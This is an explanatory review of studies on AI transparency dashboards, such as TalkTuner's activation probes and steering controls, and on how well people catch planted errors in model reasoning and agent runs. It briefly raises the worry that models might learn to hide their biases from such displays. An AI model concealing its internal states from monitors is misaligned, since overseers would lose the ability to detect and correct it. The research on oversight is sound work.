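*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that reads a chatbot's model of its user directly from the chatbot's activations, which can hold information that the text leaves out. TalkTuner is an early prototype built on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that current models far surpass. Its results are therefore better evidence of whether the idea can work than of how it would perform in a current product.

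### How TalkTuner reads and changes the user model

To train probes, the researchers needed conversations labelled with facts about the user. They found no suitable set of real conversations, so they generated 13,900 with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. A typical prompt was for a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender. Other prompts specified an age group, education level or socioeconomic status. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 infer these attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't infer education unless the conversation stated it explicitly.

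At each layer, Llama-2-Chat represents a piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers. To take a reading, TalkTuner adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the numbers at the last word. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

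Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. Each category has its own probe. For example, one probe separates older adults from everyone else, and another separates children from everyone else. On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

Asking the model directly worked much less well. When asked for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers already contained the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal, which is all a reader of the text would have seen.

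The controls work by adding a vector to the activations:

x′ = x + N · v,

where v is a direction associated with an attribute and N sets the strength of the push. The directions come from a separate set of control probes, which the researchers trained on activations at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer. They tested the controls on 30 questions per attribute. For each question they generated two answers under opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to say which answer suited which kind of user. Guessing would score 50%. The control probes scored between 93% and 100%, while the directions from the reading probes scored between 80% and 93%.

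Some of the changes were hard to foresee. The chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about getting to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low.

A panel beside the chat shows the most likely category for each of the four attributes, with a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown" and updates as the conversation goes on. The user can pin a category at 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again.

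### What nineteen users did with it

The researchers recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers. Each asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the display for another, and the display with its controls for the third.

Participants liked the dashboard and were significantly more willing to use it again than the ordinary chat window. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see the user model in future averaged 6.11, and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.00.

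Nearly half of the participants identified biased answers, often by changing a setting and comparing the results. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. The researchers had not anticipated that form of bias. Three participants noticed that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male.

The controls contributed a good deal to these discoveries. A reading alone shows what the model has apparently inferred, but any user can test whether that inference affects the answer by changing it and asking again. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) applies such controls to personal tastes, with a slider for preferences such as cost, and compares them with steering by prompt.

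But the study didn't test whether people catch more errors with the dashboard than without it. Participants explored freely rather than sorting a set of faulty and sound answers, so the study has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because two answers can differ in length or detail without any bias. The study supports the narrower claims that users valued the display, noticed some biased behaviour and felt more in control.

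Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard had described them correctly. But a correct description of the user is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's answers are reliable, since a chatbot could have a traveller's age right and still recommend a flight that doesn't exist.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead one person

With real users, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation, compared with 94% to 98% on synthetic data. One likely reason for the gap is that the synthetic users were created to display an attribute, whereas someone planning a holiday may give few clues. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of that reading is unknown. On comments from 3,044 Reddit users of known gender, the gender probe had a balanced accuracy of 85%.

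With an average accuracy of 78%, many users could also get at least one wrong reading. If errors on the three attributes were independent, all three would be right for only about 47% of users (0.78³). In practice, the probes sometimes got several attributes wrong for the same user. They classed two women as men with little schooling, one who had asked for camping ideas and another who had mentioned that she owned no dresses. Over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, the gap could be chance, but if it is real, a user can't tell from the dashboard that it is less accurate for her group.

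What counts as a correct reading is also somewhat ambiguous. The dashboard is supposed to show what the model represents, which may differ from what is true of the user. One man saw himself displayed as female while the chatbot kept recommending dresses. The reading was wrong about him, but it was useful because it apparently showed what the model represented. In another case, the model might represent the user correctly and the probe might misread it, which would look the same on screen.

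Even a faithful reading may not explain a particular answer. TalkTuner gets its reading by prompting the model to complete a guess about the user, and the model may not use that guess when it answers a question about flights. The control tests show that pushing the activations in certain directions changes answers, but the directions that worked best came from the control probes rather than the probes behind the display. The number a user sees is therefore related to the quantity the user adjusts, but isn't the same thing.

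The choice of categories also limits the dashboard. The researchers dropped an initial non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. The probes fit only one model, so a different model needs new ones.

### Discomfort and privacy

Five of the 19 participants said the chatbot's inferences about them were uncomfortable to see, and seven had privacy concerns. Some worried that companies would use the inferences for targeted advertising. One participant pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to correct the chatbot by setting their own status to "low". But another said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to ...".

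*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) looked at these reactions more closely. A separate language-model pipeline drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, and each user rated about twelve of them. The inferences show what a model could work out from the conversations, not ChatGPT's internal state.

Users were mostly curious. Their comfort averaged 3.97 out of 5 over 215 inferences, although 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average of 1.74) than with intrusive inferences that didn't (3.17). Better accuracy wouldn't remove this discomfort, because users were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they rated as accurate. These included details about gender identity and unpublished research.

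Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services used it to act on the user's behalf. A dashboard lets users see the inference but does not by itself stop others from using it. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's AI sales assistant that has a good estimate of what the buyer will spend by the end of a friendly chat.

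### When explanations increase reliance: the Delft experiment

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a more conventional dashboard that explains the predictions of a loan-approval model. They gave people a mix of right and wrong outputs to judge and included a control group. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) reported results for 245 online participants in four groups. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) added a fifth group, bringing the total to 306.

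For each of ten loan applications, participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the model's verdict and decided again. The model was right on seven of the ten. The control group saw the verdict without any explanation. The dashboard group could click through five explanations, including a ranking of the facts that most influenced the verdict and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed it. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, and for one of these groups the chatbot adapted to the reasons the participant had given. The fifth group could ask a GPT-4 agent questions in their own words.

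| Group | Final decisions agreeing with the model | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
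| Adaptive scripted chatbot | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every form of explanation made people rely on the model more, and much of the extra reliance was inappropriate. Participants who started with the right answer were far more likely to abandon it for a wrong one if they had explanations, and this effect was significant in all four explanation groups. People with explanations also corrected more of their own mistakes, but the improvement over the control group was significant only for the basic scripted chatbot.

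The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, better than the average in any group, but would have caught none of the model's three errors. So the explanations did little harm to the loan decisions overall, but they made people worse at catching the model's errors, which is what matters for monitoring. Each participant saw at most three wrong verdicts, so individual scores are coarse.

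The explanations looked more useful on the measures of understanding. Aishwarya found that when participants listed the facts that mattered most to their decision, the explanation groups' lists matched the model's own ranking more closely than the control group's did (0.88 against 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the explanations had shown those groups the ranking, and knowing it evidently didn't help them reject a wrong verdict.

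The conversational explainers didn't beat the dashboard on understanding either. The tests found no significant difference, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on the ranking measure, although in their abstract He and colleagues claim that conversational explainers could improve understanding. Aishwarya reported gains on three trust scales, but the published analysis, which adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust, found a significant effect on only one, the feeling that the system was understandable and predictable.

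He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The experiment didn't test this directly, though participants who reported more understanding also tended to overrely more. The idea is plausible, since the dashboard's charts take the same form whether the verdict is right or wrong.

The participants were mostly laypeople judging a small prediction model, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbots. But the result is a good reason not to treat the enthusiasm of TalkTuner's users as evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

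### From showing traits to warning about them

A larger study on a newer model supports the same conclusion. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot built on Llama-3.2-3B. One randomly assigned group saw a wheel-shaped chart of the chatbot's predicted personality, including how sycophantic, toxic or prone to hallucination (making things up) it would be. The other group saw only definitions of the traits.

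The predictions come from persona vectors. To make one, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to show its opposite, averaged the activations for each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The score for a user's instructions is then

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

where a is the activations at the end of the instructions and b is the persona vector. A high score means that the activations point strongly in the direction of the trait.

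The chart raised users' trust but did not change how they revised their instructions, even though revising them was the main way to respond to a bad forecast. Karny and colleagues also report that users misjudged 11 of 15 traits, and take this as a sign that people need such tools. However, they measured users' accuracy against the tool's own scores, not an independent record of how the chatbot behaved.

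Some of those scores were unreliable. When the researchers generated instructions that called for a trait at five different levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. Shorter instructions also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user might make a worrying score look better just by adding words.

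Showing such traits is a step towards a proposed dashboard that would warn the user when a safety-relevant feature becomes active inside the model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* names safety-relevant features among the internal states that future dashboards could display. Anwar and colleagues' tests give some reason to think that the signal exists, because a probe predicted unsafe answers better than text monitors did. Karny and colleagues have shown ordinary users safety-related readings, but these were forecasts made from the instructions, not warnings during the conversation. TalkTuner was still a prototype in December 2025, when Weaver described a workshop on it. Participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that models might learn to hide their biases from a display. They recommended testing probes on real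 conversations.

A live warning would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because it could go off at every turn. If the rate were 2% per turn and turns were independent, a 50-turn conversation with nothing wrong would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of setting it off at least once. Users who had seen several false alarms would have little reason to stop for the next warning.

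## Experiments with people who read a model's reasoning

The Delft participants saw charts and scripted explanations of a small prediction model. A language model's written reasoning gives people more to check, because they can examine each step. To test whether people do this, several recent experiments planted errors in the reasoning and counted how many readers objected.

### Planted errors in moral judgements

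In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each assess one moral judgement made by an AI model. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The situations came from a benchmark, and half of the verdicts matched its labels while the other half contradicted them. The workers then answered three questions in the same order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

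The researchers started with reasoning that annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it unchanged and added one of three types of error to the rest. In a hypothetical example, a picture shows a woman taking a bicycle from a rack, and the reasoning judges that she acted wrongly because the bicycle is someone else's. An omission would leave out the step about ownership. A contradiction would describe the bicycle as hers but still judge that she acted wrongly. A hallucination would add a detail that is in neither the picture nor the description, such as a broken lock.

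| Reasoning | Readers who flagged an error (95% interval) | d′ against clean reasoning | Flagged when the verdict matched the benchmark | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% (9.6–19.8) | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% (32.6–46.6) | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% (62.6–75.4) | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% (59.5–72.6) | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

The 15.5% for clean reasoning is the false-alarm rate, and the other three percentages in that column are hit rates. For omissions, the sensitivity index is

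d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75,

which is half the value for contradictions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection, a reader who saw a clean explanation beside one with an omission would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For a contradiction, the figure would be about 86%.

A smaller share of readers' flags would be correct if most explanations were sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations omit a crucial step and the other 900 are sound. At the same rates, readers would flag about 39 of the 100 and 140 of the 900, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

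Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would be a sensible assumption about an explanation written for people. But the omissions still matter, because they were also the most common error the researchers found in unedited reasoning from six models, and summaries carry a similar risk.

### Agreement, trust and tone

The last two columns of the table show how much readers relied on the verdict. When clean reasoning led to a verdict labeled wrong in the benchmark, 27% of readers reported an error, compared with 4% when the verdict was right. Some of the 27% may not be false alarms, because a reader who rejects a moral conclusion can reasonably suspect the argument for it. A wrong verdict also led readers to flag more of the real errors, but it didn't make them better at distinguishing flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. For omissions, d′, which measures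 that ability, was about 0.6 with wrong verdicts and 1.3 with right ones. Each percentage in these columns probably comes from only about 100 people.

When the verdict was right but the reasoning was bad, readers missed 69% of the omissions and nearly half of the contradictions and hallucinations. Yeadon and colleagues' automated monitors had a similar weakness. Such misses are a danger for monitoring because a system that reaches acceptable conclusions by faulty steps may fail on the next case, and its readers would have had little warning.

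Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82). Both tended to be lower when readers flagged an error, but these correlations were weaker (−0.45 for trust and −0.29 for agreement). On the seven-point scale, readers gave an average trust score of 3.02 to correct verdicts based on invented details and 1.97 to wrong verdicts with clean reasoning. Scoring this way can be reasonable if readers are judging whether the system tends to be right, but it makes a trust rating poor evidence of whether anyone has examined the reasoning.

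Readers who noticed a planted error lowered their trust to an average of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error. Of the readers shown reasoning with an omission, 27.5% missed the omission and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other two types of error. The paper's appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 35% to 42%, so the share is uncertain. Park and colleagues also point out that the results don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention, since someone who spots an error has a good reason to agree less.

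The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using hedges such as "perhaps" or expressions of certainty such as "definitely" without otherwise changing the content. Readers flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. After adjusting for the type of error and the verdict, a confident tone reduced the odds of a flag by about 39% compared with a neutral one. Agreement and trust barely changed with tone.

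These three percentages must include clean explanations, because the rates for the three planted errors alone average 58%. So confident wording may have made people less willing to object to any explanation, rather than worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones. Either effect would be a problem for a monitor who is supposed to report errors, and it would come up often, since between 35% and 50% of the explanations the six models wrote contained expressions of certainty.

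An AI judge caught far more omissions when the team told it which errors to look for. When asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, as the workers had been, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean explanations. When given definitions of the three errors, it caught 79% with the same false-alarm rate. A further instruction to look for missing premises raised the hit rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. The d′ scores for the three prompts are about 0.3, 1.6 and 1.3, so the definitions made the judge better at telling flawed explanations from clean ones, while the extra instruction mostly made it flag more of both. A short list of errors to look for might also help human readers, but the team didn't test this.

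### The layout people like and the one they check well

A better layout might help people find errors in a model's reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for presenting reasoning on 50 participants recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format. The researchers then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions, and participants had to find the faulty step or say there was none.

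| Format | What the reader sees | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound solutions | Faulty step correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer, with no request for reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step by step | The steps in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | One of five attempts, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first | A plan, then the plan carried out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
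| Subproblems | Smaller questions answered in turn | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | A general method applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning had the best results on both measures of checking. Participants preferred the plan-first format overall, but they found far fewer of its errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms. Headings and plans may make an argument look organised without making its weak step easier to see. Participants noticed changes of approach more often in the plan-first and template formats than in the others, but they agreed little about which step mattered most.

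The samples are too small to rank all six formats with confidence. In this part of the study, each participant judged one solution per format, either sound or faulty, so each row is based on at most 50 judgements. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 judgements. The gap in locating errors is much wider and harder to explain by chance. The lead in popularity is only two votes, 13 to 11.

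Several features of the design probably made the task easier than ordinary reading. The solutions averaged about four steps. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some faulty, and could notice an error by comparing them. Before planting any errors, the researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so the problems were easy for the model and participants never saw a mistake it had made by itself. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only the subproblem and template formats, so the formats were not tested on quite the same mix of errors.

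Preference and detection don't diverge as consistently as the comparison between the two leading formats suggests. Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for critical evaluation and for locating errors. They located 90.5% of its errors, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of three summary designs, the favourite had the highest error-finding rate. A display's popularity is therefore weak evidence, either way, of how well people detect errors with it.

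### Does length matter?

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer was 42 to 150 words long and consisted of an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the analysis but changed the conclusion. For example, one question asks whether a statement about free speech in modern society assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. A correct answer would explain that the statement makes no claim about history and conclude "no". An altered answer would keep that analysis but conclude "yes".

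A careful reader could have caught such errors just by comparing the analysis with the conclusion. But for most lengths, participants accepted far more of the wrong answers than they rejected:

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 28.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 20.5% | 0.3 |

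With short answers, participants rejected sound conclusions about as often as faulty ones, which is no better than chance. They did best with medium-length answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest there may be a "sweet spot" where readers have enough structure to engage with but not so much that it overwhelms them.

The evidence for an effect at that length is weak. The study had only seven wrong answers, two or three at each of three lengths, and the researchers didn't write the same answer at different lengths. A couple of unusually easy questions could have produced the pattern, and the intervals overlap. Even the longest answer was less than a page long. The study gives better evidence that people can read a sound argument and then accept a conclusion that contradicts it. Some participants commented on "a switch at the end", so the researchers suggest displaying the reasoning and the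 conclusion separately.

### Comparing visible with hidden reasoning

A control group that sees the same answers without any reasoning can show whether the reasoning itself changes which answers people accept. None of the experiments described so far had one. Lim and colleagues' answer-only format comes close, but the model produced those answers separately.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared no reasoning with brief and extensive reasoning. In one phase, participants had a piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without visible reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants deferred to the AI slightly more when they saw its reasoning, even though the reasoning should have reminded them what the AI had not considered. When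 they had no extra information, the figures were 88.7%, 90.0% and 90.7%. Whether the reasoning was brief or extensive made almost no difference to agreement, which is another reason to be cautious about the supposed optimal amount of reasoning.

More agreement is harmful only if the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately. It randomly assigned people to one of five conditions, including seeing the AI's answer alone, with the full reasoning trace, or with a summary of the trace. Each person judged eight science and mathematics problems, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Reasoning traces made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. The explanations in the Delft loan experiment had a similar effect.

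Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that explanations increased people's reliance, including on incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. Clickable sources worked better, reducing reliance on incorrect answers while increasing it on correct ones. Sources give readers something outside the model's own account to check, whereas an inconsistency only shows them what to question.

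Explanations can influence people's judgement even on questions they can answer without help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by a language model shifted people's ratings, both when they supported an answer and when they opposed it. AI raters were more sensitive to the arguments than people were, so replacing a human monitor with an automated one may not avoid the problem of persuadability.

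*LLM4Trust* (2026), an apparent counterexample, studied language models that assess how trustworthy something is. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without the model's explanations, which improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that explanations help people catch the model's errors because, as with the Delft loan verdicts, people could score well just by accepting everything a mostly accurate model tells them.

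### Displays built for checking reasoning

Designers have turned long traces from plain text into diagrams that readers can search, filter or edit, and some add automatic error detection.

In March 2026, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, described ReasonDiag, a tool for finding errors in traces that can exceed 100 steps. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on.
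2. The tool checks factual claims against web sources. It translates logical steps into formal statements and uses a solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
3. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them. Clicking on a step opens the evidence against it.

The researchers tested ReasonDiag's detector on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. It found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. A simple prompt asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. If these averages held for a set of traces with 100 faulty sentences, ReasonDiag would give its user about 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, while the simple prompt would give 66 correct flags and about 87 false ones.

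Chen and colleagues defend the tradeoff by arguing that a missed error forces someone to search the whole trace, whereas a false flag only adds one step to check. They also found that 44% of the false flags came from error propagation, in which the tool wrongly marked an early step and then everything that relied on it. A user who sees that the early step is correct can dismiss the rest together. It would take an experiment with readers to establish whether people do this, and whether they start to ignore the red marks after enough false ones.

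In the user study, sixteen participants learned the tool, used it on two flawed traces and rated it on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. No group read the same traces as plain text, and the paper reports no hit rates or false-alarm rates for the participants. Its claim that the tool helps more than "reading plain texts alone" therefore rests on users' opinions. One participant said that finding the root cause still took a fair amount of reasoning.

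*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a prototype called Hippo with an ordinary text display with editable reasoning. Hippo arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics and lets the user add, edit or delete branches before the model gives its final answer. It also pauses to ask questions when the reasoning depends on something only the user would know, such as their budget. Sixteen people used both interfaces to get advice on personal dilemmas, including one about elderly parents who could no longer manage their money but resented help.

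| Average rating (1–7) | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Participants felt more aware of the model's assumptions, which is encouraging because unstated assumptions cause many errors. But the dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone caught more mistakes. The average change in caution was not significant. Seven people became more cautious with Hippo and seven became less cautious, including one who trusted the final response more after working through the reasoning behind it.

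The pauses may be the most useful part of the design. All 16 participants answered Hippo's questions, but only four typed in their own experiences or opinions when given editable text. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." People seem to respond more to a question about a specific assumption than to a chance to change anything. A monitoring display could also ask such questions, though someone would have to check that it asks about the assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

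Other designers have also concentrated on how well people understand the reasoning. *ReTrace* (2025) was designed to compare two visualisations with the raw text on comprehension, workload and trust. These outcomes matter for a tool that people use every day, but a team could also plant errors in the same sessions and measure whether people detect them.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments with planted errors produced very different rates of detection:

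| Study | What people judged | What they could check it against | Errors caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Reasoning behind a moral verdict | The picture, the description and their own moral sense | 39–69% | 15.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Solutions to short problems | The problem and other versions of the solution | 52–95.5% (right step located) | 8–21% |
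| Friedman and colleagues | Answers to critical-thinking questions | The analysis printed above the conclusion | 25–54% | 19–29% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how easily readers could check an answer themselves. Anyone can redo one line of arithmetic, after which the model's explanation hardly matters. Moral judgements cannot be checked this way. The critical-thinking questions have right answers, but working them out takes the kind of effort that people hope to avoid by asking an AI. Ease of checking would also explain why clickable sources helped in Kim and colleagues' study. If this is right, visible reasoning is most useful when it points to something the reader can verify independently.

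The type of error also matters. Contradictions and inventions are visible on the page, but readers can notice an omission only if they know what should be there. Error type doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, though, because the changed conclusions in Friedman and colleagues' study were also contradictions, and participants caught them less often than Park and colleagues' readers caught contradictions. The wording of the question may have contributed. Park and colleagues asked about errors in the reasoning, while Friedman and colleagues asked whether the whole response was correct, which a reader could answer by looking mainly at the conclusion.

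All of these figures come from short texts. The two studies that report length used reasoning of four steps or at most 150 words, far shorter than the chains of thought in Young's tests. Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that long traces were repetitive and that they lost track of which claim supported which. Readers could well detect a smaller share of the errors in such traces, and an agent's run adds actions and tool outputs to the text. Many customers wouldn't see the full trace anyway. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users summaries in their own interfaces in March 2026, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw reasoning. The experiments with planted errors did not test vendors' summaries.

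All three studies also told people to look for errors, or at least to judge whether the answer was correct. A direct question about errors invites people to search for them, although Park and colleagues describe theirs as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny. In ordinary use, people get no such prompt. Of the 16 weekly chatbot users in Pang and colleagues' study, two never reviewed a model's reasoning and nine did so in only one to three of every ten runs. Someone who opens the reasoning in two of every ten runs and catches 69% of the contradictions there will catch about 14% of all contradictions, assuming they have no hint of which runs contain them.

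## User studies of people checking the work of AI agents

An agent's run is harder to check than a short piece of reasoning because it mixes text with clicks, web pages and files, and because the user has often been doing something else while the agent worked. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington published three twelve-person studies of this problem, all using the Magentic-UI browsing agent.

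### Watching an agent at work

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once so that the researchers could see how people check an agent while multitasking. The tasks were to answer the aquarium question, put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and save a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file. Participants could take over the browser, or click an icon beside an action to open the matching screenshot. The agent had to ask before doing anything irreversible.

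Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten tuna recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium tasks went wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed all three were in the cart because that was listed in the log, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. A list of actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do, so readers have to think of it themselves.

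The aquarium answer comes from a short calculation:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes for the family).

If the agent's guess at a child's ticket price is off by $5, the calculated saving is off by $20 but still looks plausible. That may be why half of the users whose agent had estimated the youth price didn't notice. The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. Three participants spotted this, and each wanted a different fix: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant objected, so a stricter standard could have put the number of failures above ten out of twelve.

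Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely. Checking this way saves a lot of reading but misses wrong answers that look plausible. Participants also found the trace wordy and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back." Because everyone used the same display, the study can't show whether it helped, but it does show how people miss errors despite having plenty of information.

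### Three shorter displays

The researchers then designed three summaries of a finished run. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, imagined coming back to a completed task and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The agent, which used GPT-4o, had already done the tasks, and the researchers wrote the summaries by hand.

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. It concentrates on the process.
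- The citation display explains the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase opens the screenshots behind it.
- The specification display concentrates on the outcome. It lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has met, and then the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum passes won't bring guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time per answer | Times participants went back to the full trace |
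|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 min | 4 |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 min | 2 |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 min | 8 |

The specification display appears to perform best, though also slowest, but each display was tested on its own three tasks, so its score depends on how hard those tasks were to check. One flowchart task was to find Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended, which requires reading individual reviews, while one specification task was to find gyms near a museum in West Virginia. The scoring also differed, because "impossible to confirm" counted as a proper verdict on both wrong answers in the citation set but on only one of the two in each of the other sets.

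Even without these problems, the best and worst displays differ by only six judgements. If the judgements were independent, a rough 95% interval for the 26-point difference would run from −2 to 54 points. The study also didn't test the original Magentic-UI trace as a separate display, so it can't show that any of the summaries improved on it. Participants ranked the original last in overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first because of its detail.

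### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants' written explanations of their verdicts are more informative than the percentages. Some accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One of them wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

A flowchart makes this mistake easy to make, because a box can show that the agent consulted the reviews of a hike but not that it misread them. Flowcharts are better at exposing missing steps. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent's process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. A summary of the process can therefore help people find faults in the plan while hiding faults in how the agent carried it out.

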